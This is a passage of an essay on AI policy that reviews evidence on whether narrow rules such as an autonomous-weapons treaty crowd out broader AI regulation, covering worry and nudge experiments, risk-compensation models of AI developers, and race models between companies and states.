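Arms treaties leave gaps partly where compliance is hard to verify, because negotiators limit what they can check. In 1972, satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. In 1963, instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. A ban on autonomous weapons would be especially hard to verify, since what makes them autonomous is largely software.

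How easily rivals can count a weapon also affects how long it stays unrestricted after other weapons are limited. Other navies could count cruisers fairly easily, although Italy built some that were over the weight limit. The main obstacle to limiting cruisers was that Britain and the United States disagreed about how many each needed. They took eight years to resolve this, whereas 19 years passed between SALT I and START I, and 33 between the partial test ban and the treaty banning all tests.

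Plans for further talks can help keep competition from shifting into other weapons in the meantime. According to Hall, the prospect of another naval conference gave the British Treasury a reason to refuse new ships, since there was little point in building up to a limit that might soon fall. Britain cut its cruiser building in 1927 and 1929, hoping other countries would do the same.

But governments can also build weapons to have something to trade. Before the INF Treaty, NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate them away, and in 1983 an American commission endorsed new long-range missiles partly to persuade the Soviets to accept limits. An agreement followed in both cases, so this can work, but the weapons remain if the talks fail.

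Scheduling another conference doesn't guarantee agreement either. The London treaty required its members to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement, and they did. By then Japan no longer accepted the limits on its fleet. Its delegates walked out in January 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Britain, the United States and France then signed a treaty that no longer limited the size of their fleets. Hall argues that states must want limits before they can agree on any, and that by 1935 few did.

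## Does acting on one danger weaken support for acting on others?

A narrow rule can do harm by weakening support for other measures, even if nobody takes more risk because of it. This matters most when the rule is weak and the other measures would have been strong.

Suppose a small rule cuts a danger by 2 percentage points, and a larger rule would cut it by another 20. If passing the small rule makes the larger one 5 points less likely, the expected loss is 5% of 20, or 1 point, so the offset share is a half. If it makes the larger rule 10 points less likely, the offset share is 1. In general:

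offset share = fall in the chance of the larger rule × its benefit ÷ benefit of the small rule

If the small rule makes the larger one more likely, the offset share is negative. A weak rule has little direct benefit, so even a modest effect on later politics, helpful or harmful, can be larger than that benefit.

### A limited supply of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more concern about one danger leaves less for others. She and her colleagues tested this with Argentine farmers, who rated their worry about politics, the climate and prices from 0 to 10 in two versions of a farm-planning exercise. The second added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's panel on climate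 science, restated the finding.

Taken literally, the finite pool of worry favors narrow rules once they are in place. A treaty on autonomous weapons should make people worry less about weapons, which would free up worry for other AI risks. The harm would come earlier, while campaigners were frightening people about weapons to get the treaty signed.

Weber's other idea, single-action bias, fits the fear about narrow rules better. It is the tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop, even when further steps would help. In her account, a danger raises a mental flag, and any single action lowers it. For example, radiologists who find one abnormality in an x-ray often stop looking and miss others. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s changed their growing methods, changed their pricing or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these.

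In Argentina, farmers who could store grain were less likely to insure their crops, but they may have had good reason. A full grain store already gives a farmer some protection against a bad year, so insurance is worth less to him. This reasoning doesn't justify radiologists who stop searching after they find one tumour, because finding one doesn't make a second less dangerous.

### A nudge and a carbon tax

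David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran the most direct experiments on crowding out. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they got the idea after the economist Richard Thaler complained that the only reference for crowding out was a newspaper opinion piece that Loewenstein had co-written.

A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. In these experiments, the proposed nudge was for electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The alternative was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon, which would cut emissions much more but cost people money.

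In the first experiment, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. Half could pass the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them chose the tax. The others could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. In a repeat with about 400 people, the drop was smaller, from 72% to 63%, and not quite statistically significant. Across all the environmental experiments, the average drop was 0.30 standard deviations. If half of people would otherwise support a tax, that is a drop of about 12 percentage points.

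Another experiment tested whether a measure in one domain crowds out support in another. When the tax was described as painful and was the only option, 45% of people supported it. Support fell to 26% when the green nudge was also offered, but was 44% with or without a nudge on pension savings. People gave up the tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem, so a general dislike of passing two policies does not explain the drop.

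Support for the tax also depended on the order of the decisions. In one experiment, 61% supported the tax when they decided on it first, but only 43% did when they had already decided on the nudge. Hagmann and his colleagues repeated this with 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs that involved public policy, and support for the tax fell from 76% to 59%. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at around 86%. If single-action bias were the cause, support for the nudge should have dropped too. It looks more as if people want to avoid a painful measure and use a painless one as a reason to do so.

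In the last experiment, the nudge reduced support for the tax from 70% to 60%. Telling people that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions raised support to 72%, and telling them that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes raised it to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. However, people who saw the tax first didn't receive either message. A promise to cut other taxes would probably make a carbon tax more popular with or without a nudge, so the messages may have raised support for the tax without removing the crowding out.

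These choices were hypothetical and made in about five minutes, without lobbyists, but they are still the best evidence that a mild measure can weaken support for a stronger one. How far they apply to AI depends on how people classify the dangers. If voters think of autonomous weapons and general-purpose models as one problem called "AI", a weapons treaty could have an effect like the green nudge. If they think of the weapons as a problem of war, the treaty should have an effect more like the pension nudge.

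### Does one good deed excuse the next bad one?

"Moral licensing" is psychologists' term for treating a good deed as permission for a worse one. In one field study, residents targeted by a water-saving campaign used less water but more electricity. Werfel (2017) found that reminding people how they had saved energy at home reduced their support for government action on climate change.

The wider evidence is much weaker. Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, pooled 22 studies in which researchers got people to do one thing for the environment and then measured another. People's stated intention to do the second thing rose by 0.17 standard deviations, but their actual behaviour fell by 0.03 and their support for environmental policies fell by 0.01. Both falls are tiny. If half of people would otherwise do something, a fall of 0.03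 standard deviations means about one fewer person in a hundred does it.

Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, updated this with 38 studies and 26,613 participants. They found strong support for no spillover on behaviour, with a best estimate of 0.01. They also note that other researchers have had trouble replicating moral licensing. An average near zero could still hide opposite effects that cancel out, either across different people or within the same person.

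Hagmann's team found a drop of 0.30 in support for a policy and Maki's found 0.01, most likely because the two teams tested different things. Maki's team pooled studies of what happens after people have done something themselves. Someone who recycles may come to think of herself as a person who cares about the environment, which makes her more likely to support other measures. People who merely see a cheap policy next to an expensive one have no such reason to support both, and can back the cheap one to avoid the expensive one.

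This would also explain why similarity has opposite effects in the two kinds of study. Maki and colleagues found that one good behaviour was most likely to encourage another when the two were alike, perhaps because similar behaviours can share a habit or a motive. The nudge reduced support for the tax only when both dealt with the same problem, which fits the idea that similar policies can look like substitutes. For most voters, a treaty or law that other people negotiate is more like the nudge than like a good behaviour of their own. But campaigners who spent years getting it passed may well be keener to work on the next one.

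### Climate concern during the pandemic

If people have a "finite pool of worry", the Covid pandemic should have reduced their concern about almost everything else. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into a lockdown (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*). On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. They also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

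Fifty-five percent of respondents chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose Covid. When the question was about the UK alone, almost equal numbers chose each.

Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that climate strikes, Australian wildfires and a British commitment to net-zero emissions all happened in the year between the surveys. These could have increased concern while Covid reduced it. Most of the survey questions were also about beliefs, and someone can keep believing that a problem is serious without thinking about it much.

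The share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% over the next six months. Sisco and colleagues also found that people in several countries paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic, but did not necessarily worry about it less (described in Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025, *Beyond the finite pool of worry*). They therefore distinguish a finite pool of *attention* from a finite pool of worry.

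Other results vary by country and method. In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) studied a panel of 7,998 Norwegians. Błaszczyk and Dyczek report that the panel's worry about the climate fell slightly, and they cite a study by Stefkovics and colleagues that found an increase in several European countries. In an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, Europeans who read about Covid or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. But the difference could mean either that the other crises reduced support or that the climate message raised it. Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

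Legislation may depend more on political attention than on public worry. A parliament can debate only so many bills in a year, and ministers tend to choose those in the news. A weapons treaty could therefore delay rules on general-purpose models by taking up the time of the same diplomats and committees. This could happen even if voters remained as worried as before, so surveys of public concern would not detect it.

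### A technical fix for the climate

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with tiny particles high in the atmosphere. *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering* lists worries about it, including that it could draw interest and money away from cutting emissions. As with the nudge and the tax, a seemingly cheap fix would compete with an expensive one.

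Early evidence gave little support to this worry. According to *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, a survey in the US, Britain and Canada found that more people rejected than accepted the idea of using geoengineering to keep burning fossil fuels. In British focus groups, several people said they would do more to cut their own emissions if they saw government and industry investing in geoengineering. This was most common among people who doubted climate change. Perhaps they thought nobody would consider such a drastic measure unless the danger was real.

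These answers are weak evidence of how people would behave, because the focus groups were small and few people will tell a researcher that a technical fix would make them lazy. But the answers suggest how a narrow rule could increase support for others. By signing a treaty on autonomous weapons, governments would show the public that they consider some uses of AI too dangerous to allow, and people who had dismissed the dangers of AI might take them more seriously.

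### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

The best-known dispute over crowding out in AI is about the opposite case, whether talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes an argument by David Thorstad that technology companies use talk of existential risk to appear safety-minded and reduce pressure over their products. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting apocalyptic fears distract policymakers.

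*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on this question with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or harmful various outcomes were.

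The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points. One result in the second experiment supported the idea that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. People rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result.

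A few alarming headlines don't seem to make people care less about present harms, at least not straight away. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this for individuals but notes that it doesn't settle whether institutions shift their funding and regulatory attention. The forum essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, using the result to argue that people should generally assume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false.

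The result doesn't settle the opposite worry, that narrow rules on a concrete danger, such as autonomous weapons, will reduce support for dealing with catastrophic ones. Hoes and Gilardi's data could partly test this, because one group read only about immediate harms. Their article charts that group's ratings of existential risks but doesn't estimate how much the headlines changed them. The data are public, so someone else could estimate it.

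Even that would test the effect of reading about a harm, which should increase worry, and not the effect of hearing that a government has dealt with it, which might reduce worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. If they are right, talking about nearby dangers may be a good way to get people interested in AI policy. But their study has the same limitation, because it compares messages, not rules. Its lead authors also work for an advocacy group, the Seismic Foundation.

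No direct test seems to have been published, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group that governments had just banned autonomous weapons, tell a second nothing, and then ask everyone whether they supported strict limits on general-purpose models. A third group could read about an unrelated treaty, such as one on fishing, to show whether any diplomatic success has the same effect.

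Such an experiment might also exaggerate the effect among voters, because every participant would have just heard about the ban, while many people outside the laboratory would not know about it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that public knowledge of rules such as the EU's AI Act is limited, and a law can hardly satisfy voters who have never heard of it. Hedlund's condition is similar: people compensate only for protection they notice. Legislators and lobbyists do know about existing laws, though, and a company that opposes a stricter law can point to the one already in place.

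### Do small rules prepare the way for large ones?

Supporters of narrow or weak rules often see them as steps toward broader or stronger ones. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and asks whether weaker rules would help bring about that ban. Weaker rules might make politicians more open to strong ones later, or they might cause "regulation fatigue", in which politicians ask why they need more rules when they already have some.

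Dickens found the evidence inconclusive. He could think of some weak regulations that were followed by strong ones, and others that were not. Where strong ones did follow, changing public attitudes might have produced both the weak and the strong rules. The same doubt applies to the nuclear treaties of the 1960s.

A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues examined the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. For example, a neighbour who signs a petition for a playground might later be more willing to help build it. The results were mixed, and in some studies people who had agreed to the small request were less likely to agree to the larger one.

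Even a strong foot-in-the-door effect might not apply to legislation. The theory is about one person who receives two requests and wants to act consistently. A legislature's members change between votes, and opponents of regulation may organise after losing the first one. If the effect is unreliable even for individuals, it is a poor reason to expect a weak AI law to lead to a strong one, or a weapons treaty to serve as a precedent.

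Dickens's other arguments for weak rules don't depend on anyone's psychology. A government that wants to restrict advanced AI has to know who can build it, so a modest law on monitoring developers would give it information it would need for a stricter law. If companies have to publish safety tests and can't punish whistleblowers, the public is also more likely to learn about dangerous behaviour before a catastrophe. These benefits depend on what the rule requires, and a ban on one use of AI that required no monitoring of developers would provide neither.

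Adopting one safety rule can make another harder to adopt. Dickens considers limits on exporting AI chips close to a "free win", because they could slow development abroad and reduce competition. In a reply to his essay, a reader called alesziegler objected that export controls damage the goodwill needed for international cooperation on AI. If so, the controls would make the global ban that Dickens wants harder to negotiate.

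Advocates also have limited time. Dickens thinks they would probably do more good by spending it on strong rules than on weak ones, partly because superintelligent AI may arrive soon. But he sees little downside to publicly supporting bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which were not competing with any stronger bill. Supporting a bill takes an organisation much less time than writing and promoting one.

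He does see a small risk that supporting weak rules will confuse people about what an organisation really wants. The nudge experiments suggest that advocates can be open about how little a weak rule would achieve. When people were told how little the nudge would do, 79% still supported it, compared with 82% of those who weren't told, and more of them supported the tax.

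## Would safer AI lead developers to build more dangerous systems?

Developers might build more dangerous systems if fear of a disaster is holding them back. Most work on this question consists of mathematical models, which can show when safety research would backfire but not whether real companies meet those conditions.

### A single developer

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a company deciding how capable an AI system to release. Outsiders have already done an amount S of safety work. If the system is safe, the company gets C + k, where C is the system's capability, measured by its benefit to the company, and k is the value of life without the system. If the system wipes out humanity, the company gets 0.

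The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where C is the system's capability and e is about 2.72. If S is 4, the chance of survival is 78% at a capability of 1 and 47% at a capability of 3.

A little more capability raises the payoff from a safe system by a proportion of 1 ÷ (C + k), and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1 ÷ S. The company does best where these are equal:

C = S − k
chance of survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

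If S is below k, the company builds nothing.

Suppose k is 1 and S is 2. The company chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. If safety researchers double S to 4, the company raises its capability to 3, and the chance of survival falls to 0.47. It could have kept its capability at 1 and had a 0.78 chance of survival, but its expected payoff would have been 1.56 instead of 1.89. The offset share is about 1.8.

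The backfire depends on k, the value the company would have if it built nothing. When S is 2, k makes up half of what the company stands to lose, so the company is fairly cautious, but when S is 4, k makes up only a quarter and the company is less cautious. If k were 0, the chance of survival would be 0.37 regardless of the amount of safety work, so the offset share would be exactly 1. If k were negative, meaning the company thought life without AI was worse than extinction, safety work would raise the chance of survival. Trammell considers a positive k more typical.

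This is a version of Peltzman's argument that safety devices encourage riskier driving by making it less dangerous. Doubling S lets the company have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, so safety work reduces the risk of adding capability. Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming, which is a poor way to get people to eat more potatoes.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the formula for survival. In a comment under the post, Trammell tries 1 − C²/S, in which the first increases in capability add almost no risk. When k is 0, safety work still has no effect on survival. When k is 1, doubling S from 4 to 8 lowers the chance of survival only from 0.81 to 0.78, compared with a drop from 0.47 to 0.42 under the original formula.

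### When capability has a ceiling

The model so far assumes that more capability always brings more benefit. In practice, there is a point at which a company gains nothing from a more capable system or can't build one. The table shows what happens if C can't rise above 3, with k still at 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no ceiling | Survival | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
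| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |

With the ceiling, safety work first lowers the chance of survival and then raises it. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because flying recklessly offers passengers very little.

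Trammell uses the same idea to explain why racing drivers seem to compensate more than ordinary drivers, since fear of a crash holds racers back from something valuable. But even NASCAR drivers seem to offset at most about a third of a safety gain. He thinks compensation is usually partial, partly because developers take time to respond and systems are safer in the meantime.

His most persuasive example of an offset above 1 is a thought experiment about heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol because its danger deters most people from using it. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, he expects it would eventually have more users than alcohol has now and kill more people than alcohol does.

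### Are developers holding back?

One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that the model depends on developers showing "meaningful restraint", meaning that they are giving up a lot because they worry about safety. The reader did not see this happening and thought it might never happen. If companies are already going as fast as they can, they can't speed up in response to safety work, so that work makes everyone safer.

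Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this could well change. Early systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns gave companies little reason to hold back. A system that offered utopia if it worked and a large chance of extinction if it didn't would give them a much stronger reason to hold back, and safety work could then remove that reason. He stressed that he didn't know whether the effect would be large for AI. That depends on how companies actually decide what to release, which can't be determined from the model.

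The reader also pointed out that much safety research helps people learn how dangerous AI is, as well as making it less dangerous. If companies agree about the danger, one unusually optimistic company is less likely to press ahead. This seems right, so even restrained developers would not necessarily respond to safety research by taking more risk.

Safety work can still backfire when the company is overconfident. Suppose it believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they really have. With k at 1, it chooses a capability of 3 when S is 2, and 7 when S is 4. The true chance of survival starts lower than it would without overconfidence, and still falls, from 0.22 to 0.17. The company compensates more if it overrates the improvement itself. Trammell therefore favours safety work that developers underrate, and tests that show them how dangerous their models are.

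He also suggests making moderately capable systems safer, without doing the same for more capable systems that companies are afraid to release. Another option is a policy that requires more safety work and caps capability.

The model leaves out free-riding on safety, because the company does no safety work of its own that it could cut.

### Adding a second activity

Trammell's model has only one activity, so it can't show what a narrow rule would do. The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers and is not part of his post. Suppose the developer also has a second use for AI, such as autonomous weapons. This gives it an extra benefit u if there is no catastrophe, and multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−r), so a higher r means more danger. The best capability is now:

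C = S − k − u

A ban on the second activity removes both u and r. The developer responds by raising C by u, and the logarithm of the chance of survival changes by r − u/S. If this change is negative, the ban makes a catastrophe more likely.

Suppose S = 4, k = 1, u = 1 and r = 0.2. Before the ban, the developer chooses a capability of 2, and the chance of survival is 0.497. After the ban, it chooses 3, and the chance of survival falls to 0.472. If it could not raise its capability above 2, the ban would increase the chance of survival to 0.607. The offset share without that limit is therefore about 1.2.

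The developer builds a more capable system because it has lost a benefit, not because it faces less danger. The danger r doesn't appear in the formula for C because it reduces the value of every choice by the same proportion. Banning a dangerous activity that was worth nothing to the developer would not change how capable a system it builds.

This differs from the theory of competing risks, in which protection against one danger makes people more careful about others. Being careful takes roughly the same effort whether or not they survive, so it is more worthwhile when they are more likely to live. Here, the developer enjoys the benefits of capability only if it survives, so a lower r increases the benefits and drawbacks of extra capability to the same degree.

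In this example, the developer's total benefit at the best choice of C always equals S, so its expected payoff is S times the chance of survival. Without a ceiling on capability, it would therefore take up the second activity only if doing so raised the chance of survival, and banning an activity it had freely chosen would always lower that chance. But the example assumes that the developer knows every danger and bears all of the harm, and such a company would have little need for a regulator.

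But suppose the true r is 0.4 and the developer thinks it is 0.2. The developer still chooses a capability of 2 before the ban and 3 afterwards, but the chance of survival rises from 0.407 to 0.472. The ban now helps because it stops something that was against the developer's own interests. The arithmetic is much the same if the developer knows the true danger but ignores the part that falls on other people.

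The result also depends on how the two benefits combine. In the example, they add up, so losing one makes the developer want more of the other. A military customer might instead make capability more valuable. If the second activity doubles the benefit of each unit of capability, the developer chooses a capability of 3.5 before the ban and 3 after it. The chance of survival then rises from 0.341 to 0.472, more than it would have if capability had stayed the same, so the offset share is negative.

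| What the ban meets | Capability before and after | Survival before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits that add up, danger known | 2 → 3 | 0.497 → 0.472 |
| The same, but capability can't rise | 2 → 2 | 0.497 → 0.607 |
| Danger twice what the developer thinks | 2 → 3 | 0.407 → 0.472 |
| Second activity doubles the value of capability | 3.5 → 3 | 0.341 → 0.472 |

All four cases assume that one developer receives both benefits. If a defence ministry gives up its weapons and a separate company builds general-purpose models, the company loses nothing and has no reason to build more unless the ministry starts paying it to. Models with separate upstream and downstream firms, such as the one in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), instead examine which firm supplies safety.

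### When companies compete

Competition gives companies another reason to take risks, because a cautious company may lose to a bolder one. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built a web app for exploring the safety-performance tradeoff model of this competition by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, a curve gives the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but companies then push for more performance to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

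A much simpler race, which does not use the team's equations, shows how. Two companies compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. The winner collects the prize only if its own system is safe, which again has probability e^(−C/S). The loser gets nothing.

When the companies are equally capable, a small increase in capability raises a company's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2C) and lowers its chance of avoiding disaster at a proportional rate of 1/S. These effects balance when C = S/2, so each company chooses that capability. If researchers raise S from 4 to 6, both companies raise their capability from 2 to 3, and the chance of avoiding disaster stays at 0.61. Each company's chance of winning also stays at one in two.

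Now suppose that going beyond a capability of 3 is prohibitively expensive. Modeling Cooperation call such a limit a "performance boundary". Raising S from 4 to 6 still doesn't improve the chance of survival, but raising it from 6 to 10 lifts that chance to 0.74, because neither company can respond by increasing capability further. In their own model too, small safety improvements have no effect at first, but further improvements help.

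This implies that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. Reckless companies are already at the boundary, so they can't use a breakthrough to go faster. More cautious companies can still speed up, and only large improvements are sure to make them safer. However, the model assumes that the boundary is fixed. If safety research also helps companies build more capable systems, Modeling Cooperation expects some compensation even from reckless companies, though probably less than from cautious ones.

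They consider it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In their model, this requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. An offset above 1 arises much more easily in Trammell's model. This may be partly because his company keeps everything it has if it builds nothing, while a company in a race that builds nothing leaves the prize to its rival. In the team's model, some safety improvements also reliably help, such as those that work only at lower levels of performance.

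More competitors make the simple race more dangerous. With five companies and no boundary, each chooses a capability of 0.8 times S, and the chance of survival falls to 0.45. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Past a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

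Companies can also compensate when computing power gets cheaper, because they can spend the savings on safety or performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice and finds that identical companies become less safe if extra computing power improves performance faster than it improves safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. But subsidising a company that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often makes everyone less safe, probably because the subsidy strengthens one competitor without ending the race.

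### When states compete

States may also race to deploy AI before they understand it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 that may rise by one each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At level 3 the technology is completely safe and always works.

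If there is a disaster, both states lose 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount between 0 and 1, which the draft calls "enmity". An enmity of 0.3 means that losing to the other state is about a third as bad as a shared disaster.

In an example with that level of enmity, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. The risk of the most powerful version varies, and the states' strategies vary with it. (There can be several stable pairs of strategies, and Stafford and colleagues look at the safest.)

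- Above a risk of about 20%, both states wait. If the laggard catches up before either reaches level 3, both deploy the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version while the laggard waits. If they draw level, both deploy the most powerful version.
- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have from the start.

The draft shows the resulting danger in a chart, and the figures here are calculated from its rules. If the most powerful version has a 25% risk, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%. If safety researchers cut that version's risk to 18%, the chance of disaster rises to about 9%, and if they cut it to 16%, the chance rises to about 17%. Even if they cut it to 6%, the chance of disaster is about 6%, still higher than the original 4%.

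An offset share is meaningless here because the expected benefit of making the most powerful version somewhat safer was zero. Neither state was going to use that version when its risk was 25%. The only effect of the safety work was to lead the states to use it.

Stafford and colleagues prove that this can happen when the states are evenly matched, and find the same pattern in a wide range of numerical examples when they are not. The pattern also holds when there are more states, or when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But the sudden jumps come partly from giving each state only a few options. A real government can usually test a weapon a little longer or deploy fewer weapons, which should make the response more gradual.

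Greater hostility between rivals never makes the race safer, but it makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals are already willing to deploy their most dangerous technology, so making it safer reduces the risk. States with less to fear from losing show more restraint, and a small safety improvement can undermine that restraint. The same pattern holds for reckless and cautious companies.

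A close race can also be safer than an unequal one. A developer that is behind may take a risk on its cruder technology if it badly wants to win and the technology has a decent chance of working. Catching up lets it get the same performance more safely, so it has less reason to cut corners. But a developer that is hopelessly behind or doesn't much mind losing tends to wait, so the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

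Stafford and colleagues apply the model to autonomous weapons. They wrote in a 2022 draft that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Partial safety improvements might lead governments to consider such weapons safe enough even though large risks remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes hold back small improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Trammell makes a similar suggestion about moderately capable AI.

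Holding back safety research does harm if the model overestimates restraint, because a government that was going to deploy the weapon anyway would then deploy a more dangerous one.

### An experiment with a simple race

None of these models shows how people actually behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a simple race game. Of these, 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Players competed in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

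In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

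After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time both in the group where the maximum was 60% and in the group where it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90%. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

Based on these figures, the offset share is roughly 0. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate faced a risk of about 51% in the 90% group and 33% in the 60% group. If behaviour had not changed, the lower maximum would have reduced the risk to 34%. The offset share could have been well above 1, because players in the 60% group who always chose Unsafe would have faced a risk of 60%.

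The group with a 10% maximum did choose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. However, the researchers added this group later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as their original model predicted. It is hard to compare with the others because 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was only just statistically significant, and in the later rounds it was not significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. Even taken at face value, it offset only about 3% of the reduction in risk from lowering the maximum from 60% to 10%. The reduction was so large that the offset would have been only about 16% even if the 10% group had always chosen Unsafe.

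Players responded more clearly to each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so. This came from an analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, and they warn that it doesn't prove that one move caused the next.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. The data are therefore better evidence that players copy a rival's risky move than that they act from a general fear of losing.

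If companies behave like these players, a safety breakthrough might not make them much more reckless, but one company's recklessness could spread to others. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest monitoring and credible commitments to safe development to reduce the pressure to match rivals. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that AI language models playing the same game adopted more extreme strategies than people did, so companies that let AI systems make such decisions might behave differently from the human players.

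Risk-taking in the game was also much less harmful than it could be in a real AI race. A setback cost the winner a few pounds and did not harm the loser or anyone outside the game.

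## Can a rule on AI applications make the underlying models less safe?

It can, if the company that builds the model does less safety work because the law makes someone else do it. For example, a software firm might adapt a large developer's general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes and sell the software to hospitals. If a law sets a safety standard for the finished software but places no duty on the developer, the developer can leave more of the safety work to the software firm.

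Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari studied this problem mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, first circulated in 2025. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it on 20 July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). The calculations below use the equations in the 2025 preprints.

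### A developer and a specialist

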